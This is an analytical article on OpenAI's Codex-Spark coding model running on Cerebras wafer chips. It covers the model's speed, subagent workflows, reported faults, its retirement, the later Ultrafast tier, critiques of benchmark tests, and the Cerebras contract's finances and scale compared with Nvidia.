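On 6 March, the morning after OpenAI announced GPT-5.4, the developer fingon (2026) used it to plan a minor feature and Codex-Spark to write the code. Codex-Spark wrote a couple of hundred lines in a couple of seconds. This fits the advertised speed, since 200 lines are very roughly 2,000 tokens and take 1.7 seconds at 1,200 tokens per second. The work suits a fast model because coding a feature from a plan takes many tokens and few decisions. But fingon found Codex-Spark a "bit stupid, or literal" because it didn't run the project's tests by default. The tests contained an error, which Codex-Spark fixed.

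### Many searches at once

Codex also lets a main agent hand parts of a task to *subagents*, which each have their own agent loop and context window and report back when they finish. OpenAI made subagents generally available on 17 March. Willison explains that developers can define custom subagents in small settings files and choose the model for each, so a slow, capable planner can delegate work to subagents running Codex-Spark.

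These helpers are well suited to searching a codebase. A helper might open 30 files and return only the names of the two that matter, which keeps the contents of the other 28 out of the main model's context window. A search mistake also does less damage than an editing mistake, because the main model can check the two files before it changes anything.

Jason Liu, who wrote the programming library Instructor, had 20 Codex-Spark subagents search a file system and declared that "RAG is dead", according to 新智元. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual way to give a model access to a large collection of documents. Software cuts the documents into passages in advance and stores a list of numbers that represents the meaning of each. It then answers each query by giving the model the passages whose numbers match best. Subagents that search the files directly don't need this index, which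 takes work to build and goes out of date whenever someone edits a file.

Much of the benefit of Liu's method comes from running the helpers in parallel, which also works with slower models. As an invented example, suppose a search has 20 parts, and each part takes 1,000 output tokens and five seconds for everything besides generating those tokens.

| | One helper does all 20 parts | 20 helpers work at once |
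|---|---|---|
| 65 tokens per second | 408 s | 20 s |
| 1,000 tokens per second | 120 s | 6 s |

Running 20 helpers at once makes the search 20 times faster with either model. The faster model multiplies that speedup by 3.4, though its actual gain was probably smaller because searching involves a lot of reading, and wafers speed up prefill (processing input) much less than decoding (generating output).

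Liu's verdict on RAG is also too strong. Twenty context windows of 128,000 tokens hold about 2.6 million tokens, or very roughly 250,000 lines of code. That is enough for many software projects but not for a large company's archive. 新智元 doesn't report how often the helpers found the right files. Liu joined OpenAI's Codex team soon afterwards.

This way of working also uses a lot of the wafer's scarce memory. In the earlier example of a model with 20 GB of weights, a single developer running 20 helpers with 10,000 tokens each would need almost 20 GB of KV cache, which is most of the 24 GB left on the wafer.

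Another developer, Ryan Vogel, divided the work among three models. GPT-5.4 planned and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote the code. Codex-Spark, which OpenAI had designed for writing code, instead explored the codebase, read documentation and gave second opinions. 新智元 reports that this was Vogel's first workflow without a Claude model, and that Vogel found it more efficient and cheaper. Vogel can't have used this workflow before GPT-5.4 came out in March, although the article presents Vogel's view as a reaction from Codex-Spark's earliest users.

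### Seven months of limited access

Access to Codex-Spark hardly widened after February. *The April 2026 Model Deprecation Wave* (Vaughan, 2026) still lists it as a research preview for Pro subscribers only. OpenAI removed the larger GPT-5.3-Codex from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers in early June, and Codex-Spark remained available there for about three months longer.

The change confused some subscribers. In *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person believed the larger model was still available on "the $100 plan", but another could find only Codex-Spark listed under Pro. The thread suggests that Codex-Spark was by then available for $100 a month, though a forum remark is weak evidence of the price.

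Meanwhile, OpenAI released other small models that could do the same jobs. Vaughan recommends GPT-5.4 mini for fast iteration, subagents and lightweight tasks, and mentions no restriction to Pro. Its 400,000-token context window was about three times the size of Codex-Spark's. It cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, while Codex-Spark had no public price. OpenAI also reported a SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.4 mini that was slightly higher than Codex-Spark's best. Codex-Spark's main remaining advantage was therefore its speed.

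### What developers complained about

Users often complained about the small context window. A minor feature that fingon built used 62% of it, or about 79,000 tokens. Vaughan puts GPT-5.3-Codex's window at 400,000 tokens, about three times as large, though fingon had guessed ten times. 新智元 mentions a developer who hardly used Codex-Spark on sizeable projects, because even reading logs or getting to know the code filled the window and forced them to start a new conversation.

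Codex-Spark's speed made its context window limit more noticeable. At 1,000 tokens per second, it could fill the whole window with its own output in just over two minutes, while GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed more than an hour to fill its larger one. Files and tool results also take up much of the window, and a faster agent requests them sooner.

新智元 also reports that Codex-Spark invented API endpoints, produced unreliable JSON and strayed from tasks with several steps. An endpoint is an address at which one program offers a function to others. In the online shop, the model might write code that requests the 50-euro threshold from `/shipping/free-limit`, which doesn't exist. Such code looks reasonable and fails only when it runs, so the model's tendency to skip tests made this fault harder to catch. JSON is a common text format for passing data between programs, and one missing bracket can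 make a whole reply unreadable to the receiving program.

A fairly small difference in reliability could explain the drift on longer tasks. If one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 95%, and neither corrects its mistakes, they complete three-step tasks 94% and 86% of the time, but 20-step tasks only 67% and 36% of the time. A developer may therefore hardly notice which model is weaker when asking for small changes, but will notice quickly when handing over a long task. Real agents can recover from some errors, so these numbers only illustrate the tendency.

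新智元 doesn't say how common any of these faults were. Some of the harshest comments were replies to the retirement announcement, which probably attracted people with strong opinions. A developer called argofowl found Codex-Spark fun but unusable, and hadn't used it in months. Another joked that its 67 remaining heavy users would be sad. 吕 writes that opinion was divided and that some developers praised its speed on mechanical work such as reorganising code.

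新智元 also argues that programmers are always better off waiting 17 minutes for code that works than two minutes for code full of bugs. This exaggerates the difference in accuracy, since GPT-5.3-Codex also failed more than 40% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro.

### A spare allowance

Some of the people who regretted the retirement mainly missed the separate usage limit. By September, many developers were running out of their allowance for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. When that happened, they switched to Codex-Spark, according to 新智元. Chubby, a commentator well known among developers, asked for a "GPT-6-Spark" for this reason.

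For subscribers, Codex-Spark's separate limit had become extra capacity included in their plan, which makes usage numbers harder to interpret. Someone who turned to Codex-Spark only after using up the main allowance still counted as a user, but might have preferred any other model with a free allowance.

### The retirement

Sottiaux announced the retirement around Friday, 11 September, citing falling use and better models, and wrote that it was time to make room for the future. In a follow-up, Sottiaux expressed disbelief that OpenAI had ever released a model with such a long name.

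The exact day of the shutdown is unclear. 新智元 lists the model as retired on 11 September, but that was probably the announcement date, since 新智元 wrote in the same article that it expected the shutdown a week later.

Neither 新智元 nor 吕 gives a figure for the fall in use. Few people outside the Pro plan ever had access, so the decline shows only that Pro subscribers lost interest, not how many other developers would have wanted a fast small model. It is also weak evidence about demand for speed, since those subscribers had several newer models to choose from.

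吕 argues that a niche model that has to be adapted and operated separately is no longer worth the effort once a stronger model runs fast enough on the same hardware. 新智元 adds that the two models competed for a limited number of wafers. Both explanations are plausible, but they are the journalists' own. The reasons Sottiaux reportedly gave did not include a chip shortage.

OpenAI had already retired GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex in June, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on 31 August. Spark's seven months were not unusually short, since GPT-5.4 mini lasted less than six.

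### A full-size model at 750 tokens per second

Four weeks before announcing Spark's retirement, OpenAI previewed the model that would replace it on Cerebras chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), published on 13 August, introduced a service tier that ran the full GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 output tokens per second, or up to 14 times the speed of Standard, the ordinary tier. The Standard speed used in this comparison was about 53 tokens per second, according to 机器之心's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6 Sol被OpenAI加速了14倍* (2026). An intermediate tier, Priority, was 2.5 times as fast as Standard, which would be about 130 tokens per second.

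Developers who use the Ultrafast tier get the same model as before and choose only how quickly it answers. Codex-Spark was a separate, weaker model, so developers had to decide whether each task was easy enough for it, and sometimes found out too late that it wasn't. OpenAI acknowledged that real-time speed had until then usually required a smaller or more specialised model.

Sol is a quarter slower than Codex-Spark was at its original 1,000 tokens per second, which matches 新智元's figure. It is 37.5% slower than Codex-Spark's later speed of 1,200. The difference hardly affects the time a whole task takes. In the first example, a bug fix with 6,500 output tokens and 30 seconds for everything else, Codex-Spark would take 35.4 seconds at its later speed and Sol would take 38.7. A developer would wait about three seconds longer and get a much more capable model, assuming Sol needed no more tokens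 or attempts.

However, most of Codex-Spark's users couldn't switch to Ultrafast when it appeared. OpenAI offered it only through the API, to a select group of business customers, and said access would grow with capacity. Pro subscribers therefore lost Codex-Spark in September without automatically gaining Ultrafast. They had access to more accurate models, but these weren't necessarily faster.

### Guesses about Sol's size

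Neither OpenAI's nor Cerebras's announcement gives Sol's parameter count or the number of wafers one copy occupies. Er confirms only that Cerebras spreads the model's layers over several wafers.

A wide range of sizes for Sol would fit its advertised speed of 750 tokens per second, or 1.33 milliseconds per token. If Sol had a trillion parameters at one byte each, its weights alone would fill 23 wafers. At the 5 microseconds per transfer that SemiAnalysis reports, passing each token through them would take about 0.12 milliseconds, or 9% of the available time. With 100 wafers, the transfers would take half a millisecond, which could still leave enough time for the calculations. Speculative decoding would relax this time limit further.

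### Cerebras's test on office tasks

Cerebras used GDP-Val, a benchmark of economically valuable knowledge work, to test how much time Ultrafast saves on whole tasks. On 31 July it ran Sol on the Standard and Ultrafast tiers, in Codex at medium reasoning effort. Because both runs used the same model, agent software and effort setting, this comparison isolates speed much better than OpenAI's comparison of Codex-Spark with GPT-5.3-Codex.

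新智元 gives the average times over six tasks:

| Part of the task | Standard | Ultrafast | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the model | 450 s | 68 s | 6.6 times |
| Tools and other work | about 12 s | 15 s | none |
| **Whole task** | **462 s** | **83 s** | **5.6 times** |

Tool time accounts for only part of the gap between 5.6 and 14. If the model's time had fallen by a factor of 14, it would have gone from 450 seconds to about 32. Adding 15 seconds for tools, the whole task would have taken 47 seconds, almost 10 times faster than before. The rest of the gap is there because the model's time fell by a factor of only 6.6.

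That time probably includes prefill and queueing as well as decoding. If these took 39 of the 450 seconds, and just as long with Ultrafast, decoding would have taken 411 seconds on the Standard tier and 29 on Ultrafast. That would be a full 14-fold speedup in decoding, and it matches the measured Ultrafast total of 68 seconds.

Another explanation is that Sol rarely reached 750 tokens per second, which OpenAI gives as a maximum. If the Standard run had been all decoding at 53 tokens per second, Sol would have written about 24,000 tokens. Writing that many in 68 seconds requires an average of only about 350 tokens per second. Sol might also have written more on the Ultrafast runs, since the length of a model's output varies between attempts. Cerebras published neither the token counts nor the average generation speed, so it's unclear how much each cause contributed.

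Er reports no loss of quality, which is plausible for the same model on different chips, but the six tasks are weak evidence for it. 新智元 describes them as matched for quality, and if Cerebras chose tasks on which both answers were equally good, the test could not have found a difference. Six tasks are also a small sample for estimating a typical speedup, and these were close to ideal for a faster chip because the model accounted for about 97% of the time in the Standard runs.

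### Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours

Cerebras's other test compared Sol with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions in fields such as chemistry, economics and literature. Most of the questions require expert knowledge. Sol on Ultrafast answered all of them in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, about seven times as long. Er describes the accuracy as comparable.

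This test is weaker evidence about the chip, because the model and the agent software also differed. Cerebras ran Sol in Codex and Fable 5 in Claude Code, both at xhigh reasoning effort, but each model's developer decides how much reasoning that setting produces. A run of Sol on the Standard tier would have shown how much of the sevenfold difference came from the hardware.

Sol's sevenfold advantage in time is again smaller than its advantage in generation speed. Er gives Ultrafast as 11 times faster than Fable 5, based on speeds reported by Artificial Analysis, which implies about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5. If the questions ran one after another, Sol took 16 seconds per question and Fable 5 took 113. At full speed, Sol could have written about 12,000 tokens per question and Fable 5 about 7,700. Sol may therefore have reasoned at greater length, which would explain the smaller advantage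 in time. As with GDP-Val, a lower average speed for Sol would also explain it.

Cerebras dates the Fable 5 run to 13 to 15 July, but three calendar days contain only 72 hours, less than the 78-hour total. Either the run continued into a fourth day, or the total adds up the times of questions that ran in parallel. If the questions ran in parallel, the 78 hours measure total work, and the actual wait was shorter.

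Ultrafast helps an individual user more when each step needs the result of the one before, as in an agent loop, than on a benchmark like this. The benchmark's questions don't depend on one another, so a company in a hurry could send hundreds of them to ordinary servers at once. Er similarly recommends Ultrafast for problems that deserve a person's full attention and the Standard tier for routine tasks that can run in parallel.

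### From overnight runs to several rounds a day

OpenAI also said its engineers used Ultrafast when a system failed. They had Sol read logs, summarise discussions, suggest the next checks and help prepare a fix, but they remained responsible for judgement and for deploying the fix. Researchers used Ultrafast to search internal sources, query data and summarise what they found.

OpenAI's most ambitious example concerns its own researchers, who commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. With Ultrafast, OpenAI saw this cycle shortening enough to allow several rounds in one working day. Faster cycles could speed up AI research considerably, because researchers often choose the next experiment based on the results of the last.

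OpenAI published no measurements to support this. It didn't report how many researchers worked this way, how long a round took before and after, or whether the extra rounds led to better results. Er quotes Jeffrey Wang, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finished before he had time to switch to something else. His account is believable for short tasks, but it doesn't show that a night's work fits into a few hours.

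The gain depends on how much of the night goes into generating text. To fit three ten-hour rounds into a nine-hour day, a researcher would have to cut each one to three hours. If only generation gets faster, it must have taken up about 7.5 of the original ten hours at a 14-fold speedup, or about 8.2 at the 6.6-fold speedup that Cerebras measured for time spent on the model. An agent that mostly reads, writes and analyses could meet this condition, but an experiment that trains a model on GPUs for eight hours could not, because Ultrafast doesn't shorten the training.

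A smaller speedup can still help if the researcher is the bottleneck. A five-hour experiment started at 5 p.m. finishes at 10 p.m., and its results wait until morning. If the experiment takes two hours, the researcher can start one at 9 a.m., read the results before lunch and start another. The number of rounds per day rises from one to perhaps three or four, although each round is only 2.5 times faster. This effect may explain some of the change that OpenAI described.

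The customers' evidence has the same weakness, because OpenAI selected the customers and their comments and gave no results from their work. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street called the increase in speed "impressive" and said it let developers work in a more focused way. OpenAI suggested uses in which a late answer loses value, such as detecting fraud during a transaction, helping a shopper before they abandon a purchase or solving a customer's problem during a phone call.

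### Ultrafast after GPT-6

The name Ultrafast soon stopped referring only to Cerebras hardware. On 1 October, Harris (2026) announced an Ultrafast mode for the newer flagship in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*. The mode ran on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs instead of the Cerebras chips that Codex-Spark used, and was available through the API and to eligible users of Codex and ChatGPT Work. Some Codex users therefore got a fast flagship model within about three weeks of the announcement that Codex-Spark would retire.

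Harris, writing for Nvidia, says Astra's fast mode is up to eight times as fast as its Standard mode. This doesn't show whether the GPUs were slower than Cerebras's wafers, because Harris doesn't give a speed in tokens per second and Astra's normal speed may differ from Sol's. If Astra's Standard mode also ran at 53 tokens per second, its fast mode could reach about 420, close to the fastest speed Shan and colleagues recorded for a large open model on eight Blackwell GPUs.

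OpenAI reached this speed partly by using its own models to improve the software that runs on the GPUs. Philippe Tillet, who leads OpenAI's inference work, said Astra could write high-performance *kernels*, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another. Better kernels could recover some of the speed that GPUs lose in the pauses between kernels, without new hardware. Harris also points out that a company can use the same GPUs for training when demand for fast answers drops. Nvidia has an interest in both arguments, but OpenAI's choice of GPUs for its flagship's fast mode supports them.

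OpenAI's August announcement gave no price for Ultrafast. Even without a surcharge, faster output lets a developer spend money faster. GPT-6.1 Sol, a later model in the same line as GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $10 per million output tokens at the ordinary rate, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT-6.1 Sol delivers near-flagship intelligence at a quarter of the cost* (2026). At that price, an agent that writes continuously costs about $1.90 an hour at 53 tokens per second and $27 an hour at 750. Each task would cost the same, but a developer who used the time saved to run more tasks would spend more in total.

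A model on special hardware can also become outdated quickly. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after only seven days, so by late September GPT-5.6 Sol was two versions behind. A company that offers its newest model on two kinds of chip has to adapt and test its software on both for each release.

Harris's announcement covers only Astra, so it leaves open whether OpenAI runs another GPT-6 model on Cerebras wafers. In November, Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said that business with OpenAI had grown between the second and third quarters and would probably grow further, according to 新浪财经's *Cerebras Systems首席执行官：OpenAI业务* (2026). That growth doesn't show which models the wafers were running.

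## The Cerebras contract and OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia

Codex-Spark ran on the first part of a much larger order. On 14 January 2026, four weeks before the model's release, OpenAI and Cerebras announced that OpenAI would add 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing to its services. Companies often measure data-centre deals by electrical power because it limits how many chips a site can run. According to OpenAI (2026), the capacity would come online in stages through 2028 and gradually take on more kinds of work. Sachin Katti of OpenAI described the strategy as a "resilient portfolio" that matches systems to tasks, so Cerebras would be one supplier among several.

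At about 25 kilowatts per wafer, 750 megawatts could power at most 30,000 CS-3 machines, and fewer in practice because cooling and other equipment also need power. In the earlier example of a model with 20 GB of weights, each wafer had room for one full-length conversation or about 30 conversations of 8,000 tokens, so the whole order could hold at most 30,000 full-length conversations at once, or about 900,000 short ones. That would be plenty for a premium coding service, but not for all the ways hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT.

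### Ten billion dollars or twenty

Neither company gave a price in January. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the deal at more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with the matter. In its May prospectus, Cerebras put it at more than $20 billion. Both figures appear to cover the same order, since the capacity was 750 megawatts in each case and Cerebras describes the $20 billion deal as the one it announced in January. Cerebras (2026) gave the higher value again in its first-quarter results, also for 750 megawatts.

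The cost of the hardware also suggests that the January figure was incomplete. Xie and colleagues estimated that the parts for one CS-3 cost about $450,000, so parts for 30,000 machines would cost about $13.5 billion. If a quarter of the power went to cooling and other equipment, there would be enough for only 22,500 machines, but their parts would still cost about $10.1 billion. A contract worth only slightly more than $10 billion would have left Cerebras almost nothing for buildings, electricity, staff or profit. A price of $20 billion, or about $27 million per megawatt, leaves a plausible margin.

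So the order probably didn't grow. "More than $10 billion" is true of a $20 billion contract, and Bloomberg's sources may have known about only part of it, or left out costs such as electricity. Nothing in Cerebras's account suggests that the companies agreed on a higher price between January and May, though they could have.

The period over which OpenAI will pay is less clear. Claw Times, a news site that relays Cerebras's April filing and reporting by CNBC, writes that OpenAI will spend the $20 billion over three years. That is hard to reconcile with analysts' forecasts. *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (Prior, 2026) gives Cerebras's forecast revenue as roughly $950 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027. Even if all of that came from OpenAI, more than $16 billion would be left for 2028 alone. More likely, the last machines will start work in 2028, and OpenAI will pay for each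 group over several years after it starts.

OpenAI also has an option to buy another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. At the same price per megawatt, the total would cost about $53 billion. OpenAI doesn't have to use the option, so these figures are the maximum under the present terms, not a forecast.

### A loan and a possible stake

OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest, which comes to $60 million a year, or about 12% of Cerebras's 2025 revenue. Converge Digest describes the loan as working capital, and Claw Times reports that it was meant to help pay for data centres.

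Cerebras needs money early because it hosts the systems itself. It has to order the wafers, build the machines and rent the data-centre space before it can charge for the service. It used to earn most of its revenue by selling machines, which customers pay for much sooner.

In December 2025, Cerebras also gave OpenAI *warrants* for up to 33.4 million shares. A warrant is a right to buy shares from a company at a fixed price, called the exercise price. The holder can use a warrant only after it *vests*, which means that the conditions attached to it have been met. Its value is then

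$$\text{value} = \text{vested shares} \times (\text{market price} - \text{exercise price})$$

These warrants vest fully only if OpenAI buys enough computing from Cerebras. They are therefore a kind of volume discount that Cerebras gives in shares instead of cash. OpenAI had made a similar deal with AMD in October 2025, when it received warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each.

The table assumes that the exercise price of the Cerebras warrants is also close to zero. Its last column uses a hypothetical rule that the warrants vest evenly as OpenAI buys up to 2 gigawatts. The 750 megawatts already ordered would then earn OpenAI 37.5% of the shares.

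| Cerebras share price | All 33.4 million shares | 12.5 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| $386.34 (highest price, 14 May) | $12.9 billion | $4.8 billion |
| $185 (offering price, May) | $6.2 billion | $2.3 billion |
| $105.36 (close on 4 December) | $3.5 billion | $1.3 billion |

OpenAI would probably have to buy far more than 750 megawatts to earn all the shares, so the warrants' full value should be compared with the $53 billion that 2 gigawatts might cost, not with the $20 billion contract. At the offering price, the warrants would be worth $6.2 billion, a discount of about 12%. At the December price, the discount would be less than 7%.

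The shares would have no votes, so OpenAI would gain financially but would not gain control of Cerebras. If OpenAI exercised every warrant, it would own about 13% of the company, counting only the shares outstanding after the offering and those issued through the warrants.

These arrangements make Cerebras's sales a less reliable sign of demand. OpenAI lends Cerebras money to build computing capacity, then pays to use that capacity and earns Cerebras shares by doing so. A large order can also raise the price of those shares. OpenAI does receive real computing for its money, but a customer that gets shares with each purchase may buy more than it would without them.

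Cerebras's accounts show some of this effect. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that standard accounting rules require Cerebras to subtract the cost of customers' warrants from its revenue. Cerebras also publishes "core" revenue, which leaves out that subtraction and some costs that it passes on to customers. In the second quarter of 2026, core revenue was $209.9 million, up 103% from a year earlier, while revenue under the standard rules was $180.1 million, up 74%. The lower figure better reflects what customers effectively paid, because shares given to a customer are a real cost to the other shareholders.

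### The share offering

The contract transformed Cerebras, which had been a fairly small company. Its revenue was $24.6 million in 2022, $78.7 million in 2023, $290.3 million in 2024 and $510 million in 2025, according to its *Prospectus Summary*. The OpenAI order was worth about 40 times its revenue in the year before. Cerebras reported a profit of $237.8 million for 2025, but it lost $75.7 million excluding a change in the value of a financial contract and the cost of paying staff in shares.

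Codex-Spark had a small role in selling the shares. Cerebras wrote in the summary that with its technology, "OpenAI's Codex-Spark users turn ideas into working software in seconds". Cerebras could show investors a product already in use, although the great majority of the order was still to come.

In May, Cerebras went public, selling 30 million shares at $185 each and giving the banks that ran the offering the option to buy another 4.5 million. It raised $6.4 billion in total, which is consistent with the banks buying all the extra shares. Cerebras called this the largest initial public offering by any semiconductor company. The share price more than doubled on 14 May, then fell for most of the year. By the end of November, it was about 46% below the offering price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026).

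The $6.4 billion may not be enough. Together with a $1 billion private investment, OpenAI's loan and an $850 million credit line, it brought the total Cerebras had raised or arranged to about $9.3 billion. Based on Xie and colleagues' estimate, the parts for OpenAI's machines alone could cost between $10 billion and $13.5 billion. Cerebras can pay for later machines partly with revenue from earlier ones, but only if the earlier ones start on time. Wheatley reports that in November Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said the company was looking at further ways to finance its growth.

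### Behind schedule

Cerebras is supposed to deliver 250 megawatts each year from 2026 through 2028. In November 2026, Feldman said the first capacity for OpenAI was behind schedule because contracts for data-centre space had been delayed, according to Sina Finance (2026).

In its second-quarter report, Cerebras (2026) announced that it had 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity "under contract". The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Details Q2 2026 Results* reports that this includes sites already running and sites due by the end of 2027. The capacity has to serve Cerebras's other cloud customers as well as OpenAI. OpenAI's schedule calls for 500 megawatts by the end of 2027, which would leave about 100 for everyone else if every site opened on time.

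Cerebras's revenue gives a rough idea of how much computing capacity it was running for OpenAI by the autumn. OpenAI accounted for 34% of Cerebras's third-quarter revenue, according to Prior, which comes to about $79 million when applied to the core revenue of $230.9 million. If OpenAI pays the contract's $27 million per megawatt evenly over four years, or about $1.7 million per megawatt each quarter, $79 million would pay for about 47 megawatts. The estimate would be about 35 megawatts with payments over three years and about 59 with payments over five.

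That would be between a seventh and a quarter of the 250 megawatts planned for 2026. The estimate could be well off, since the actual payments may be uneven and may cover other services. But it fits Feldman's account of a late start and OpenAI's decision to limit Codex-Spark to Pro subscribers while it added capacity with Cerebras.

Manufacturing seems to have been less of a problem for Cerebras than data center space. In August, the company said it would increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026. But a machine earns no revenue until it has a site with enough power and cooling, and Cerebras has to find those sites because it promised OpenAI a hosted service.

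### What each side could lose

Cerebras depends on OpenAI more than its current revenue suggests. At the end of September, it had $26 billion of unfulfilled orders. OpenAI made up only about a third of sales, but around three quarters of those orders if most of its $20 billion contract was still outstanding. OpenAI's share of sales will probably grow as Cerebras fulfils the contract.

Cerebras warns in its prospectus that losing business from any of a few large customers would harm it, and names OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division AWS, the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 and the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI. It also warns that failing to meet its obligations to OpenAI would harm it, so the late data centres are more serious than an ordinary delay.

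On Thursday, 3 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below target. Investors reacted the next day, and Cerebras's shares fell almost 18% to $105.36, although nobody had reported any change to the contract. Prior puts OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as in September. Even paying Cerebras $5 billion a year would take only a tenth of that, but OpenAI has promised far more to other suppliers.

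New customers reduce the risk only slowly. Cerebras signed a contract with Microsoft in October, after agreements with AWS and Oracle, but its unfulfilled orders grew by just $1 billion in the third quarter. Feldman expected the first revenue from Microsoft in early 2027.

OpenAI has less to lose relative to its size. If Cerebras failed, OpenAI could lose some of the $1 billion it lent the company, and if the machines arrived late, it would have less fast capacity than planned. It has also committed to hardware that suits only some of its work. If GPUs become fast enough for most users, OpenAI may have to pay for wafers it no longer needs, or use them for tasks GPUs could do more cheaply.

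The contract is for computing capacity, not any particular model, so Codex-Spark's short life was not a loss of this kind. OpenAI could use the same kind of machine for the full GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast. The agreement to design future models for future Cerebras hardware could make such moves harder. A model whose layers fit neatly on a wafer might run faster there but need extra work before it ran well on GPUs. That would benefit Cerebras by giving OpenAI a reason to keep buying.

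### A few per cent of OpenAI's orders

Codex-Spark did very little to reduce OpenAI's reliance on Nvidia. When OpenAI released the model, it wrote that GPUs "remain foundational" to how it trains and runs its models. With Codex-Spark, some requests from a limited group of subscribers ran on Cerebras chips. Those subscribers also kept using larger models, and the main one at the time, GPT-5.3-Codex, ran on Nvidia hardware.

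The whole Cerebras order is also small next to OpenAI's other announcements:

| Supplier | Announced capacity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | at least 10 gigawatts (letter of intent) | September 2025 |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | October 2025 |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs itself | October 2025 |
| Cerebras | 0.75 gigawatts, with an option for 1.25 more | January 2026 |
| Amazon | 2 gigawatts of its Trainium chips | February 2026 |

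Cerebras accounts for less than 3% of this total. The Nvidia entry is the least firm, because a letter of intent is not a binding order. In February 2026, OpenAI announced more specific plans for Nvidia systems, with 3 gigawatts for inference and 2 for training. Using those 5 gigawatts instead of 10 raises Cerebras's share only to about 3%. The fairest comparison may be with the 3 gigawatts for inference, since OpenAI bought the Cerebras machines for inference, but Nvidia would still supply four times as much capacity as Cerebras.

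Power is only a rough measure, because a megawatt of wafers and a megawatt of GPUs do different amounts of work. GPUs with large batches usually serve more users, so Cerebras's share would probably be smaller if measured in tokens.

According to Prior, the rating agency S&P estimated earlier in 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about half of the unfulfilled orders at Oracle, which builds and rents out data centres. Those orders have since grown to $664 billion, so OpenAI's share must be in the hundreds of billions, more than ten times the Cerebras contract. Oracle's largest site for OpenAI, in Abilene, Texas, uses Nvidia GPUs.

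These are plans, and the systems OpenAI actually uses probably depend on Nvidia even more, because the first chips from the AMD and Broadcom deals were not due until the second half of 2026. OpenAI said it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing in 2025. The estimated 47 megawatts at Cerebras would still be only about 2.5% of that older, smaller total.

Cerebras is a small supplier, but OpenAI now has models running on its very different chips and can point to them as a working alternative when negotiating with Nvidia over fast inference. If having that alternative lowered the price of $100 billion of Nvidia equipment by 2%, OpenAI would save $2 billion, a tenth of the value of the Cerebras contract. Neither OpenAI nor Nvidia has published prices that would show whether this has happened.

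Adding suppliers also doesn't protect OpenAI from a disruption at TSMC, which makes Cerebras's WSE-3 and the main AI chips of Nvidia and AMD. An earthquake or a blockade that stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan would affect all three suppliers at once.

### Was Codex-Spark the first OpenAI model off Nvidia?

Several news reports described Codex-Spark as OpenAI's first production model to run on non-Nvidia chips. When OpenAI retired the model, 吕's headline called it the first test product of the company's "de-Nvidia-isation".

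OpenAI's models had run on non-Nvidia chips for paying customers almost two years earlier. In 2024, AMD and Microsoft said that Microsoft was using AMD's MI300X chips to run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in its Azure cloud. Microsoft, not OpenAI, chose the hardware for that service, but these were OpenAI's main commercial models.

TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, are a possible earlier example, but the evidence is weaker. In June 2025, Reuters reported that OpenAI had begun renting TPUs to help run ChatGPT. A few days later, OpenAI said that it was testing some TPUs and had no plans to use them at scale. The two accounts could both be true if a small test handled real requests.

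Cerebras had also run an OpenAI model on its wafers before, offering GPT-OSS-120B to its own customers after OpenAI released it in August 2025. But anyone may run an open model on any suitable chip, so OpenAI didn't have to decide anything about its own products.

The claim is true only in a narrower form. Codex-Spark was the first model that OpenAI released in one of its own products and publicly described as running on chips from an Nvidia rival. Bloomberg's February headline was accurate because it said only that Codex-Spark was OpenAI's first model using Cerebras chips.

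### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia responded to the demand for fast inference before OpenAI and Cerebras announced their contract. On 24 December 2025, the chip company Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia and that its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff would join Nvidia. CNBC put the price at about $20 billion. In 2026, Nvidia turned this technology into its own SRAM-based system, the Groq 3 LPX.

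By October, GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode was also running on Nvidia's ordinary GPUs, less than eight weeks after OpenAI introduced the tier on Cerebras chips.

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced that they would work together for several years. Nvidia explains that their joint system splits each request between two kinds of machine, so that each does the work that suits it best. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks handle prefill, Cerebras's CS-3 machines handle decoding, and Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates them.

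After the GPUs process the input, they must send the KV cache to the wafers, which need it to generate the answer. In the earlier example of a model with 48 layers, the cache took up about 98 kilobytes per token. An input of 96,000 tokens, the median that Xie and colleagues found for coding agents, would produce a 9.4 GB cache, which would take about 63 milliseconds to send over the wafer's 150 GB per second connection. A developer would barely notice one such delay, but an agent that repeated the full transfer in 30 requests would add almost two seconds.

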